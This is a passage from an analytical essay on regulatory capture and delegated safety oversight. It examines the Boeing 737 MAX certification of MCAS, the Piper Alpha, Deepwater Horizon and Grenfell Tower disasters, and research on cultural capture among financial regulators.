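| Aircraft Evaluation Group | Set the training that pilots needed, and agreed to drop MCAS from the manual | Nothing until after the first crash |
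| Aircraft Certification Office | Took part in test flights | They knew, because it affected their tests, but did not tell the other offices |

The hazard rating of MCAS also affected how closely anyone examined it. American certification practice ranks the effect of a failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and a single fault must not be able to cause a catastrophe. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS movement in normal flight as major, which made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. The rating rested on the assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and quickly counteract it. Federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". Several representatives knew of this test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required them to.

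The assumption was also weak because, as the US National Transportation Safety Board found in September 2019, Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the stabiliser movement in isolation. A faulty sensor also sets off other alarms, so pilots on real flights had to work out what was wrong amid several warnings. *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system* (Shepardson and Freed, 2019) quotes the international panel's related finding that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS "as a complete and integrated function".

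Some representatives saw the danger. In 2016, after a test pilot had trouble controlling the aircraft, one of them asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing concluded there was "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. A representative also asked about false sensor readings, but his colleagues largely dismissed the question, and neither concern reached the FAA.

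Both concerns proved correct. On Lion Air flight 610, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the Java Sea. The sensor had failed in the same way on the previous flight, and that crew had regained control by cutting power to the stabiliser. The airline contributed to the accident because the captain of the earlier flight did not record how his crew had regained control. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had no known technical trouble before take-off, but MCAS activated four times in six minutes.

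### What the engineers reported about pressure

In November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorised representatives. Of those who answered, 39 per cent perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Two senior managers on the MAX programme told the committee's staff that they had known about the results but did not consider undue pressure a significant problem.

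The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, surveyed the FAA's safety staff for the agency between October 2019 and February 2020. In the service that certifies aircraft, 56 per cent of respondents thought outside pressure interfered with safety decisions, and 54 per cent thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. Across the whole safety organisation, 43 per cent were unhappy with delegation. One employee described meetings with Boeing as "showing up to a knife fight with Nerf weapons". The complaints were mostly about senior leaders, while 71 per cent of respondents believed their immediate manager supported safety and 69 per cent felt comfortable reporting concerns.

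Only 1,814 of 7,147 employees answered the FAA survey, and dissatisfied people may have been more likely to respond. Even if everyone who didn't respond was satisfied, the 43 per cent would still represent about 780 people, or 11 per cent of the organisation's staff. The survey also came after the crashes, which had probably changed how employees saw their agency. Boeing's survey is better evidence because employees answered it before the crashes.

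Neither survey shows that pressure changed a particular decision. In the MCAS cases, the House committee documented representatives who raised a problem inside Boeing and dropped it once their colleagues found that it broke no rule. Fear may have played a part, but so may the habit of equating compliance with safety. Like the fitter with his residue, the representative who asked about repeated activation had a reasonable worry that no requirement covered.

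### Capture or too few engineers?

The committee's staff described the FAA's oversight as the result of regulatory capture. Their best evidence is that senior managers had sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, told the committee about one such case involving the Boeing 787. An FAA engineer had proposed enclosing the aircraft's lithium batteries in a steel container in case they caught fire. Managers did not support him and left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who decided against a container. In January 2013, batteries on two 787s produced smoke and fire. The FAA grounded the fleet and then required a vented steel container.

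The other reading is based on staff numbers. The Joint Authorities Technical Review counted 24 engineers, only six of them senior, in the office that oversaw Boeing. There were more than 60 representatives for each engineer, and two technical staff for each Boeing aircraft programme. The Transportation Department's Inspector General reported in 2015 that the FAA had no adequate way to work out how many people it needed for this oversight, and that its inspectors' findings often concerned paperwork errors. After the crashes, according to AVweb, the Inspector General concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process for the MAX, but that weaknesses in the process led to a "significant misunderstanding" of MCAS.

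Boeing's secrecy fits the second reading better. If the FAA had done whatever Boeing wanted, Boeing would have had little reason to disguise a new function, and the 2013 email suggests that it still expected the FAA's specialists to cause trouble if they understood the software. The FAA did sometimes act against Boeing, and by 2015 it had 13 enforcement investigations open against the company. Boeing settled them for $12 million, with up to $24 million more to pay if it didn't meet its obligations under the settlement. However, Boeing's gross profits were many billions of dollars a year, and in mid-2019 the *Washington Post* reported that it had missed some of those obligations without incurring the further penalties.

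The shortage of engineers was also partly a result of policy. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. The agency set up a committee, co-chaired by an FAA manager and Boeing's lead adviser on delegation, and expanded delegation on the committee's recommendations. In February 2017, unions representing FAA staff warned that a planned reorganisation would cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 per cent, and that checks after approval would probably miss unsafe features. This was partly political direction, since Congress had given its instruction openly, but Boeing also helped to design the system that supervised it.

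On this evidence, limited capacity and withheld information explain the approval of MCAS better than regulatory capture does. The battery case does suggest capture, but it is a single dispute described by an engineer on the losing side, so it cannot show that managers consistently deferred to Boeing. The two explanations can also reinforce each other, because a manager with few specialists is less able to challenge a confident company. More engineers alone would not have been enough, since FAA test staff knew about the redesign but the information went no further.

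### How aviation earns its safety record

Defenders of delegation point to how safe flying has become. In August 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers in US commercial aviation had fallen by 95 per cent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death. This record is hard to reconcile with strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the regulation.

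These figures are weaker evidence that delegation itself is safe. Engines, pilot training, weather forecasts and collision warnings also improved during those years. The system in which Boeing selected its own representatives had been fully operating for only about half of the period, and aircraft certified before then can fly for decades. The figures also cover only American airlines. In May 2019, two months after the second MAX crash, the FAA's acting head told foreign officials that there had been one fatality in ten years and 90 million flights. Neither MAX crash counted because the airlines were Indonesian and Ethiopian.

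The sociologist John Downer offers another explanation of aviation's record in *Trust and technology* (2010). He argued that the FAA delegates because only the people who work on an aircraft have the experience needed to judge it. So in practice, the agency judges the engineers and decides how far to trust them. A larger staff would reduce the agency's dependence on these engineers but not end it.

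Downer's *Rational Accidents* (2024) asks how airliners can be so reliable when tests cannot prove that they are. Regulators want a catastrophic failure of a system to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A thousand aircraft flying ten hours a day would take about 270 years to fly that many hours. According to Downer, manufacturers reach such reliability by changing their designs slowly, flying them in huge numbers, and investigating every accident. Engineers can then trust a new model largely because it resembles an old one whose faults they have already found. Reactors lack this advantage because there are few of them and each accident is so damaging.

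If Downer is right, the FAA's formal approval and the choice of who signs it contribute less to the safety record than they appear to. Safety then depends mostly on keeping changes small and on engineers recognising the ones that are not. Earlier 737s had flown without MCAS, so their half-century of service could not show how the system would behave, even though the MAX looked like a cautious update. According to AVweb, the Inspector General's office identified the same gap, finding that the FAA's guidance "does not adequately address integrating new technologies into existing aircraft models".

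Downer's account also shows why learning from accidents is an uncomfortable basis for safety. The MAX kept flying for more than four months after the Lion Air crash. The FAA grounded it only after a second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### What Congress changed

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but changed its terms. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path or override the pilot without being commanded to. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. If these rules had applied to the MAX, Boeing would have had to disclose that MCAS was such a system, and the FAA would have had to examine how quickly pilots were expected to react.

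The Act also requires the FAA to approve each new representative a design company selects, allows representatives to speak to the agency directly, and sets civil penalties for company supervisors who interfere with their work. But the company still pays the representatives. An expert panel that the Act created reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganised its unit in ways that made retaliation harder, though managers could still retaliate through pay and the ranking that determines who is laid off first.

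The Act barred the FAA from approving new airliners after the end of 2022 unless they had a modern system for alerting the crew. Two further versions of the MAX were going to miss the deadline, and Congress exempted them in December 2022 in exchange for other safety improvements.

Delegation to Boeing has since expanded again. After the crashes, the FAA took back the issuing of airworthiness certificates for the MAX and had its own inspectors review each new aircraft in person. In 2022 it did the same for the 787 because of production defects. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a blog post that supports delegation, says FAA officials tried to return this authority in August 2023. The Inspector General found that they had no objective criteria for the decision and had relied on three inspections for the 787. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an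 Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which halted the plan.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's general authorisation for three years. From September 2025 Boeing and the FAA issued airworthiness certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks, and since 20 July 2026 the FAA has again allowed Boeing to issue them for all new MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA (2026) justified the change with eight months of data, in which it found comparable production quality whether Boeing or FAA inspectors had issued the certificates. The FAA will continue to inspect and audit the factories.

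The comparison is better evidence than three inspections, but it covers only part of what went wrong with the MAX. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an aircraft matches its approved design, so it would not have stopped MCAS, which was in the design. It should have stopped another fault, because the approved design included an alert to tell pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, and on most MAX aircraft that alert did not work. A Boeing representative knew this in 2017 but did not tell the FAA, and Boeing kept delivering the aircraft. Representatives now have a legal right to report such a fault directly, but the alternating weeks did not test whether they would use it.

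## Industry-written standards and certificates: offshore drilling and building safety

Boeing's engineers apply the FAA's own rules when they approve part of an aircraft for the agency, but some safety regulators get even their rules from industry. They adopt a technical standard drafted by a trade association, or accept a certificate from a private body that manufacturers pay, and the outside text then has the force of a rule. The regulator may employ nobody who could have written that text or find its mistakes. Regulators relied on industry in these ways before the Piper Alpha fire in the North Sea in 1988, the Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, and the Grenfell Tower fire in London in 2017.

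### How a private text becomes a rule

An American agency usually adopts a private standard by naming it, with its edition, in a regulation. Companies must then follow the standard as if the agency had written it. Since 1996, federal law has directed agencies to use such standards where practicable. An agency that adopts one is therefore following public policy and has not necessarily given in to industry. Using private standards saves public money and lets manufacturers in many countries build to one specification.

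The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, published its first standard in 1924, on drill pipe threads. Everyone gains when pipes from different makers fit together, and it hardly matters to the public which thread the makers choose. According to Delimatsis, Bijlmakers and Borowicz (2023), in *Organizational Responses of Transnational Private Regulators after Major Accidents*, API has since developed nearly 700 standards and recommended practices, and national regulators use them more than those of any other body. Many of them concern safety, where interests diverge more because a stricter standard costs API's members money, while part of the protection goes to other people, such as contractors' crews and coastal towns.

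A drafting committee can weaken a standard without anyone behaving badly. Suppose ten companies sit on a committee and a standard needs seven votes. The most careful company tests a valve every week, the next every two weeks, and so on down to one that tests every ten weeks. If each company votes only for a rule it already meets, a two-week rule gets two votes, and the strictest rule that can pass requires a test every seven weeks. A regulator who knew the same facts might have chosen two weeks. Real committees are less mechanical, and a large firm may favour a costly rule that its smaller rivals can't afford. But after the Deepwater Horizon accident, oil industry officials said that API's safety standards had failed to reflect "best industry practices".

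The committee also decides what companies must measure, as with the bench test that covered only clean relief valves. If a regulation names the 2004 edition of a standard, that edition stays binding until the agency amends the regulation, even if the committee has since improved the text. If the agency wants a change that the committee doesn't, it must write its own version, which requires the specialists it lacked when it adopted the standard.

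A builder who reads a certificate for a wall panel relies on the certifier, who relies on a laboratory's report about whatever sample the manufacturer sent. The manufacturer also decides which tests to commission and which results to pass on, so it can report selectively unless somebody demands the full list of tests. The certifier has a reason not to demand it, because a client who finds one certifier too strict may go to another.

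### The North Sea before and after Piper Alpha

In the 1970s and 1980s, Britain's Department of Energy was responsible both for getting oil out of the North Sea quickly and for keeping the workers safe. Private bodies such as Lloyd's Register surveyed each platform and issued the certificate of fitness that the law required. The department had few inspectors of its own, and they visited only occasionally.

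The criminologist W. G. Carson examined this arrangement in *The Other Price of Britain's Oil*, published in the early 1980s, and found that tolerance of non-compliance had become institutionalised. The Conversation's *The oil industry has yet to learn lessons of Piper Alpha* (2013) summarises his explanation, which he called the "political economy of speed". The government wanted oil revenue and the companies wanted a quick return, so weak regulators either ignored breaches or shared the view that production came first. Carson's statistics were limited because the official offshore figures were hard to compare with those for onshore industries. He later thought his argument had also seemed less credible because the British sector had not yet had a major disaster. In 1980 most members of a government committee advised leaving safety with the Department of Energy.

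On the evening of 6 July 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. The fire burst pipelines that carried gas from neighbouring platforms, and 167 people died. The linked Tartan platform kept its oil and gas flowing while Piper burned. The Conversation attributes this to the view that shutting down production could end a manager's career.

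Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry and reported in 1990. An inspector had visited Piper Alpha in the month before the fire, and Cullen judged the department's inspections too superficial to be of much use. The certificate of fitness could not have helped much either, because it covered the structure and equipment, and the accident began with a failure to pass on information between shifts.

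On Cullen's recommendation, the government moved offshore safety to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which had no duty to promote oil production, and in 1992 it made safety cases compulsory. In a safety case, the operator identifies everything that could cause a major accident on its installation, describes how it would prevent or survive each one, and argues that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable, meaning that any further precaution would cost grossly more than it was worth. The operator may not run the installation until the HSE has accepted the case. The operator can cite an industry standard as evidence of good practice, but following the standard is not enough if a further precaution would be reasonable.

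The safety case transfers a good deal of work to the regulator, because inspectors must judge whether the operator has considered every risk instead of checking for required equipment, such as a valve. Baram, Lindøe and Renn, in *In Search of Robustness*, contrast the British scheme with the American one, which combined detailed government rules with many industry standards and hardly changed over decades. They consider the most innovative regime to be Norway's, in which companies audit themselves under government supervision.

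For his thesis, *Power, Ideology and the Regulation of Safety*, the sociologist David Whyte (1999) interviewed offshore workers, onshore managers and inspectors. He concluded that the new British regime had failed to protect workers and that the HSE had let it deteriorate. The reforms had come at a bad time for the industry. Whyte (1995) quotes a historian who says that drilling in the British North Sea fell by 40 per cent in 1986 after oil prices collapsed. In 1993, as operators were preparing their first safety cases, the industry started a joint programme to cut costs. Whyte used Gramsci's idea of hegemony to explain how the companies' claims about commercial necessity limited what the state would demand.

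Whyte also reviews a dispute about how strict inspectors should be. Keith Hawkins, who studied regulatory enforcement, argued that inspectors depend on companies for specialised knowledge of hazards and prompt reports of incidents, and that companies might withhold both if inspectors punished them more often. Frank Pearce and Steve Tombs replied that companies exist to make a profit, so inspectors should not expect them to protect workers out of goodwill. Both arguments could be right, in which case an agency that relies on companies for information risks losing it by using the punishments that companies take seriously.

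Workers could in theory have checked the safety cases, since they knew the platforms. But The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, published in 1993, questions how much they had helped prepare the cases, and notes that unions had not received the skills and technical language needed to audit them. This was Bråten's "model monopoly", in which only one side has the concepts for the discussion. Woolfson, in *Safety on North Sea oil platforms is being hampered by free market philosophy*, also reports that an official inspection of Piper Bravo, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha, found serious maintenance failings. Some sources claimed that 11 important safety valves had not worked properly during a shutdown.

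Whyte openly took the workers' standpoint, and an offshore workers' union let him use its library and files. His interviews are good evidence of what people on the platforms thought about the regime, but they can't show whether it prevented deaths. Weaver, an American legal scholar, cites figures that favour the European approach. From 2004 to 2009, the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones. The American commission that published the figures thought differences in regulation were the most likely reason. However, the European figures also cover Norway, and most such deaths occur in small accidents, so the comparison is weak evidence about the chance of another Piper Alpha.

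### The standard that delayed a rule

The US Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982, inspected offshore rigs and also collected the government's revenue from leases and royalties. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, the National Commission that President Obama appointed to investigate the Deepwater Horizon accident found that MMS had "a built-in incentive to promote offshore drilling". The agency was also short of staff. An Interior Department board set up after the accident counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 facilities in the Gulf. Industry was only partly to blame for this, because the commission found that members of Congress and several administrations had also resisted or failed to support attempts to strengthen the agency.

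In 1991 MMS began work on a rule that would have required every operator to have a safety management programme, a documented system for finding and controlling hazards. As Delimatsis and colleagues recount, API asked the agency to wait while it wrote its own standard. MMS agreed and helped draft it. API published the standard, Recommended Practice 75, in 1993 as voluntary guidance.

MMS then spent years encouraging companies to adopt the standard voluntarily. When it proposed binding rules in 2006 and 2009, API objected that the industry had an admirable safety record, that companies could fit voluntary programmes to their own cultures, and that a detailed plan on paper would not ensure better performance. The second proposal was still pending on 20 April 2010, when gas from BP's Macondo well exploded on the Deepwater Horizon rig. The accident killed 11 workers and released more than 4.9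 million barrels of oil. In October, the government made safety management compulsory, with API's standard as the core of the rule.

This episode comes close to Carpenter and Moss's definition of corrosive capture. API acted deliberately and repeatedly against a rule that the government later considered necessary. It is harder to show that the 19-year delay caused the accident. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011), in *Changing Business as Usual*, found that BP already advertised "consistent management processes" and "rigorous risk management" but lacked reliable ones. Some crews of Transocean, the rig's owner, complained that the company's safety manual was hard to navigate. Five weeks before the blowout, 46 per cent of surveyed Deepwater Horizon crew members felt that some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.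 API had a fair point about plans on paper, but this was also a reason for the government to check how companies used them.

BP's record also shows how a true statistic can mislead a regulator. The company reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. But an injury rate mostly counts slips, sprains and falls, which have little to do with the risk of an explosion. In 2005, during this improvement, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded the safety of individual workers but paid too little attention to the processes that could cause a disaster.

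A gap in the technical rules mattered more directly on the night of the blowout. Before leaving a well, a crew can lower the pressure inside it and watch whether it rises again, a sign that oil or gas is leaking in. The Deepwater Horizon crew ran this test and wrongly concluded that the well was sealed. The commission found that no MMS regulation or written industry protocol required the test or explained how to run or interpret it. An agency that took its list of necessary precautions from the industry's documents was likely to repeat their omissions, which drilling specialists on its own staff might have noticed.

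The companies also ignored information they had. Halliburton's cement formula for sealing the well repeatedly failed the company's own laboratory tests, and its managers let the job go ahead, apparently without first confirming a good result. The regulator never saw those tests, so no standard could have helped it.

API gained influence after the accident. The commission advised the industry to set up a safety body separate from API because it considered API culturally unsuited to lead reform. Safety+Health's *Government, industry unprepared for risks* reports API's objection that a "single incident" should not cast doubt on the whole industry. In March 2011 API created the Center for Offshore Safety as one of its own units and could approve the centre's board members and annual plans. The centre accredited auditors for the new safety programmes and wrote standards for their work, and in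 2013 the regulator gave it a formal role. Delimatsis and colleagues conclude that the crisis made API a supervisor as well as a rule-maker.

In 2013 the government added four requirements that API's standard lacked, including workers' authority to stop dangerous work, and barred operators from using their own staff as auditors. But the US Chemical Safety Board (2016) still considered API's approach to offshore safety management outdated. The Board criticised the new rules for setting no general goal of reducing risk, and presented the safety case as an alternative.

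### Gifts and borrowed expertise

A month after the blowout, the Interior Department's acting inspector general published *Island Operating Company, et. al* (Kendall, 2010), an investigation of MMS's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana. According to the report, inspectors there routinely accepted meals, shooting contests and other gifts from the companies they inspected. Two inspectors flew on a private plane to a college football game in Atlanta with a manager from an offshore company. One of them later wrote in an email that he took gifts only from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". In 2008 an inspector carried out four inspections of one company's platforms while negotiating a job with that company.

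This was misconduct, but the report doesn't connect it with Deepwater Horizon. A different district, New Orleans, issued the permits for the Macondo well. The gifts at Lake Charles had mostly stopped after January 2007, when MMS dismissed a New Orleans supervisor for accepting a gift from a drilling contractor. He later pleaded guilty to making false statements by not reporting it. Federal prosecutors declined to bring charges over Lake Charles. Enforcement also continued despite the friendships. The company named in the report's title helped to run platforms whose owners paid $572,500 in fines between 2004 and 2009.

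Kendall was more worried about how easily inspectors moved between the industry and the agency. MMS relied on hiring people with experience on the platforms, many of whom had known the companies' staff since childhood. Stricter ethics training can stop inspectors from accepting gifts such as football tickets, but it can't give the agency another source of people who understand a blowout preventer, the stack of valves that should close off a well in an emergency. The government later split MMS's leasing, revenue and safety work among separate bodies, which dealt with the conflict of interest over revenue but not the shortage of expertise.

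### Grenfell Tower

Early on 14 June 2017, a fire that began in a fridge on the fourth floor of Grenfell Tower spread up the outside of the building, killing 72 people. During a refurbishment that ended in 2016, builders had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely. The BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths* reports that the public inquiry found fault and incompetence at almost every company involved.

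English building regulations required, in general terms, that outside walls adequately resist the spread of fire, and official guidance described ways to meet this requirement. For many panels, the guidance accepted a rating called Class 0, which was based on small-scale tests of how a product's surface behaved in a fire. A thin sheet of aluminium does well in such tests whatever is behind it, so the rating could be accurate about a panel's surface but nearly useless for predicting how the panel would behave once fire reached its core.

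The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report*, published in September 2024, shows that the government had good reason to know this. In 2001 the Building Research Establishment (BRE) ran large-scale tests for the responsible department, and a panel with a polyethylene core and a Class 0 rating burned violently. The department neither published the results nor tightened the guidance. In July 2014, cladding specialists discussed with an official how builders were misreading the guidance on such panels. He agreed that it needed clarifying, but no clarification was ever issued. The inquiry concluded that the department was well aware of the danger by 2016, and that the government's campaign to cut regulation had so dominated the department's thinking that officials ignored or delayed even matters of life and death.

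BRE was the government's building laboratory until it was privatised in 1997. After that, it advised ministers on fire safety and also tested products for the companies that made them. The inquiry found poor reporting, a lack of scientific rigour and, in some cases, a wish to accommodate customers. BRE's staff advised manufacturers on how to pass its tests. The department had also weakened the advice it received by limiting the scope of the investigations it paid BRE to carry out and sometimes ending them before they reached a conclusion.

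The manufacturers went much further. The inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding and insulation:

| Company and product | What the inquiry found |
|---|---|
| Arconic, cladding panels | It knew from tests in 2005 that the panels burned far worse when folded into the box shape later used on the tower, and withheld this from a certifier |
| Celotex, insulation | After a failed test in 2014, it passed a second with fire-resisting boards hidden at critical points, then marketed the product for tall buildings |
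| Kingspan, insulation | It kept relying on a test from 2005 after changing the product, although later tests of the new version had failed badly |

Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product or misled any certifier.

Two certifiers turned these claims into certificates that builders trusted. The British Board of Agrément, a private body that manufacturers pay, certified Arconic's panels without having the worst test results. Local Authority Building Control, which represents councils' building inspectors, issued a certificate for Kingspan's insulation that contained false statements about how it burned. The inquiry blamed incompetence, weak checks, and a conflict between keeping customers and examining them rigorously, but did not think the certifiers had joined in the manufacturers' deception. Inspectors then accepted certificates that appeared to come from experts, and few asked to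 see the tests.

In 2018, the government banned combustible materials from the outside walls of new residential buildings over 18 metres tall. Officials still need tests to decide what counts as combustible, but they no longer have to judge whether a whole wall with combustible parts will be safe in a fire. The ban has the same advantage as breaking up banks in McCarty's example.

The inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would issue product certificates itself and see a manufacturer's full testing history. The Construction Index's *Grenfell report exposes BRE post privatisation failings* interprets this as a call for state certification in place of private certification. In February 2025 the government accepted 49 of the inquiry's 58 recommendations in full and the other nine in principle. It agreed to create the regulator but not to let it test or certify products, arguing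 that a body that did so would have a conflict of interest when it policed the market. Private laboratories and certifiers therefore keep their role, under closer supervision, and manufacturers still pay them. In January 2026 the existing Building Safety Regulator left the HSE to become a separate body, as a step towards the new regulator.

### Which failures needed dishonesty?

Neither Carson's account nor Cullen's inquiry depends on corrupt officials. An honest inspector who believed Britain needed the oil and who had a day or two on a platform would have missed much the same things. The certifying bodies could also have done their job perfectly without checking how one shift passed information to the next.

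Dishonesty was proven in the Gulf, but it explains little about the blowout. Even if MMS had replaced every inspector who had taken a gift, it would still have lacked a safety management rule, and its regulations would still not have covered the pressure test. API delayed the rule by lobbying openly, with arguments that MMS could have rejected. Power-knowledge explains the omission of the test from the regulations better than capture does, because there is no evidence that anyone in the industry wanted to keep it out.

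Deception mattered far more at Grenfell. If the insulation manufacturers had been honest, they would have reported the failed tests, and their products would have been much less likely to reach tall buildings. Arconic would have told its certifier how badly the folded panels burned. But the polyethylene in the panels did more than the insulation to spread the fire up the tower, and a panel with a polyethylene core could get a Class 0 rating without any deception. Honest builders who followed the official guidance as many people read it might have put similar panels on other towers. Unlike the inspector with the relief valve, the department had seen the dangerous product burn in a test it had paid for.

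## Shared training, careers and identity

Even if no company had ever bought them a meal, the offshore inspectors at Lake Charles who had worked on the platforms would probably have shared the oil workers' sense of which faults matter. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that this kind of cultural capture depends on whom an official trusts and admires. Power exercised through discourse, by contrast, can limit even an official who distrusts the industry.

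### Identity, status and relationships

Kwak developed the idea to explain why American bank regulators so often took the banks' side before the financial crisis of 2007–2009. He thinks officials are more likely to adopt a position that comes from people in their social circle, people of higher status, or people they see as members of their own group.

In one experiment he cites, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees, even though they had been assigned to platoons at random. A regulator may similarly see the industry as her own group. In 2010, staff setting up a new agency to protect borrowers visited a large financial firm, where an executive mistook a bank regulator's employee for one of the visitors and introduced himself. "No, I'm one of you," the employee said. Bank regulators typically keep staff permanently at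 large banks.

Kwak's *Cultural Capture in Black and White* describes a case with more at stake, in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, was deciding whom to pursue over a mortgage investment that Goldman Sachs had sold. James Kidney, a veteran SEC lawyer, wanted to pursue senior executives, but colleagues opposed him. The head of the investigating team wrote in an email of "good people who have done one bad thing". Kwak takes the email as evidence of sympathy among SEC staff for people like themselves, though he accepts that the SEC might not have been able to win the broader case.

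Status can influence people even when it is irrelevant to the decision. In one experiment, players in a bargaining game were told that some of them were "stars" who had done well in a trivia quiz. The experimenters had chosen the stars more or less at random, but other players still offered them more money. Before the financial crisis, bankers had wealth, glamour and the support of famous economists. Kwak gives the example of rules on how much capital a bank must hold against losses. The old rules treated every mortgage as half as risky as every commercial loan, which everyone knew was wrong. The alternative was statistical models that had prestigious academic support but had been little tested in practice. An official who could not follow the mathematics might reasonably have trusted the economists, but she also gained some prestige by agreeing with them.

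Relationships matter because people care what those they meet regularly think of them. One study found that supermarket cashiers' speed depended on how productive the colleagues behind them were, unless their shifts rarely overlapped. The blogger Steve Randy Waldman wrote "I have been corrupted, a little" after a friendly meeting with US Treasury officials, though the only material benefit he received was cookies.

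Industry has an advantage here because its representatives visit more often. In early 2011 the head of the American derivatives regulator said that more than 90 per cent of 475 recent meetings had probably been with large institutions or corporations. Such closeness may make regulators deferential. ProMarket reports that in 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim of Columbia University to examine its supervision of banks. He reported that a number of people thought supervisors showed the banks "excessive deference" and so looked for problems less aggressively.

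### Influence or honest agreement?

Regulators may agree with an industry simply because it made a good argument. In the 1990s, Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank over late fees on her credit card. While the case was under way, the main federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. Under the rule, Citibank's late fees had to comply only with the law of South Dakota, where it had based its card business, and the Supreme Court ruled in the bank's favour. Officials may have supported the rule because they felt comfortable with bankers, or because they believed, plausibly, that credit would be cheaper if banks did not have to follow fifty different state laws on fees.

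Kwak admits that he cannot separate these explanations. Researchers can change a person's group or status in a laboratory while keeping everything else the same, but they can hardly do this with working regulators. He therefore expects that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture determined a decision. Deregulation also had other causes. Academic finance appeared to justify it, think tanks promoted it, and presidents from Ronald Reagan onwards appointed officials who already favoured it.

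People have always had friends and admired success, so these mechanisms alone cannot explain why regulation loosened when it did. Kwak suggests that they grew stronger because bankers' pay rose far above officials' pay and new financial products were harder to judge on their merits, which left officials more reliant on people they trusted. He also argues that a government that guards only against bribery leaves other kinds of influence unchecked. That argument is a good reason to look for cultural capture, but it does not show how common such capture is.

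A British case suggests that social influence may be only part of the explanation. Banks sold millions of people payment protection insurance to cover loan repayments if they fell ill or lost a job, but many buyers did not need it or could not claim on it. Heims (2025), in *The limits of regulatory capture*, traced how the Financial Services Authority dealt with these sales and concluded that people invoke capture "too easily" to explain regulatory failure. Heims could explain the agency's approach only by combining capture with the agency's concern for its reputation and its organisational blind spots.

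### Turning the idea into something measurable

*Cultural capture among regulators* (2025), a London School of Economics systematic review of 39 studies, found seven descriptions of cultural capture and ten mechanisms that might produce it. It grouped them under five concepts: closeness, homogeneity, avoidance, identities and networks. Kwak's group identification and relationships fit easily among these, but status has no heading of its own.

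Under the review's definition, an influence is cultural capture only if it biases regulators towards the firms and marginalises other viewpoints, so an official who hears all sides and then agrees with the industry is not culturally captured.

The review also proposes 33 behavioural indicators, or observable signs in a regulator's conduct. Mishra (2025), in *Why Cultural Capture Demands a Rethink of Regulatory Basics*, credits the framework to Alexandra Chesterfield and gives one warning sign from her research, that officials start to call the firms they oversee "clients". An official might also use the word because her agency's handbook does. The indicators are new tools for future research and have yet to be validated. To do that, researchers would have to show that regulators who display more of them make more lenient decisions in comparable cases. Of the five concepts, identities already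 had some statistical support, from a survey of Dutch financial supervisors.

### The Dutch survey

When Veltrop and de Haan (2014) surveyed Dutch financial supervisors for *I just cannot get you out of my head*, about half of the country's supervisors had come from the industry, because the authorities needed people who understood its products. Veltrop and de Haan sent an anonymous questionnaire to everyone responsible for supervision at the Dutch central bank, where they both worked, and at the country's financial markets authority. They analysed 254 responses but do not report a response rate, so it is hard to know how well the respondents represented their colleagues.

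Respondents reported having worked in finance for an average of 4.9 years before becoming supervisors. To measure how strongly they identified with the financial sector, the researchers asked them to rate statements such as "when someone criticizes the financial sector, it feels like a personal insult" from 1 to 7. Similar questions measured how strongly they identified with being a supervisor. Average identification was 3.2 with the sector and 4.5 with the supervisory profession. To measure task performance, the researchers asked respondents how their boss would rate their work.

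Supervisors who had worked longer in the industry identified with it more, but the link was weak. About 6.4 more years of past employment (one standard deviation) was associated with an increase of 0.18 standard deviations in identification. The simple correlation was 0.17, so past employment accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in identification.

The simple correlation between identifying with the sector and task performance was −0.05, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Veltrop and de Haan found a negative effect only after accounting for other differences, including how strongly people identified with their profession and their employer. After this adjustment, performance was 0.17 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation increase in identification with the sector. There is a good reason to adjust, because people who identified with the sector also tended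 to identify with their profession, and those who identified with their profession rated their work more highly, which could hide any harm from identifying with the sector. But the result depends on whether the researchers adjusted for the right things.

Multiplying the two links gives the indirect effect of past employment. By this route, six more years in finance went with performance about 0.03 standard deviations lower, a difference too small for a manager to notice. Among supervisors with a weak professional identity, identifying one standard deviation more with the sector went with performance about 0.4 standard deviations lower. The link almost disappeared among those with a strong one. Veltrop and de Haan therefore think it more practical to strengthen supervisors' professional identity than to cut their contact with the industry.

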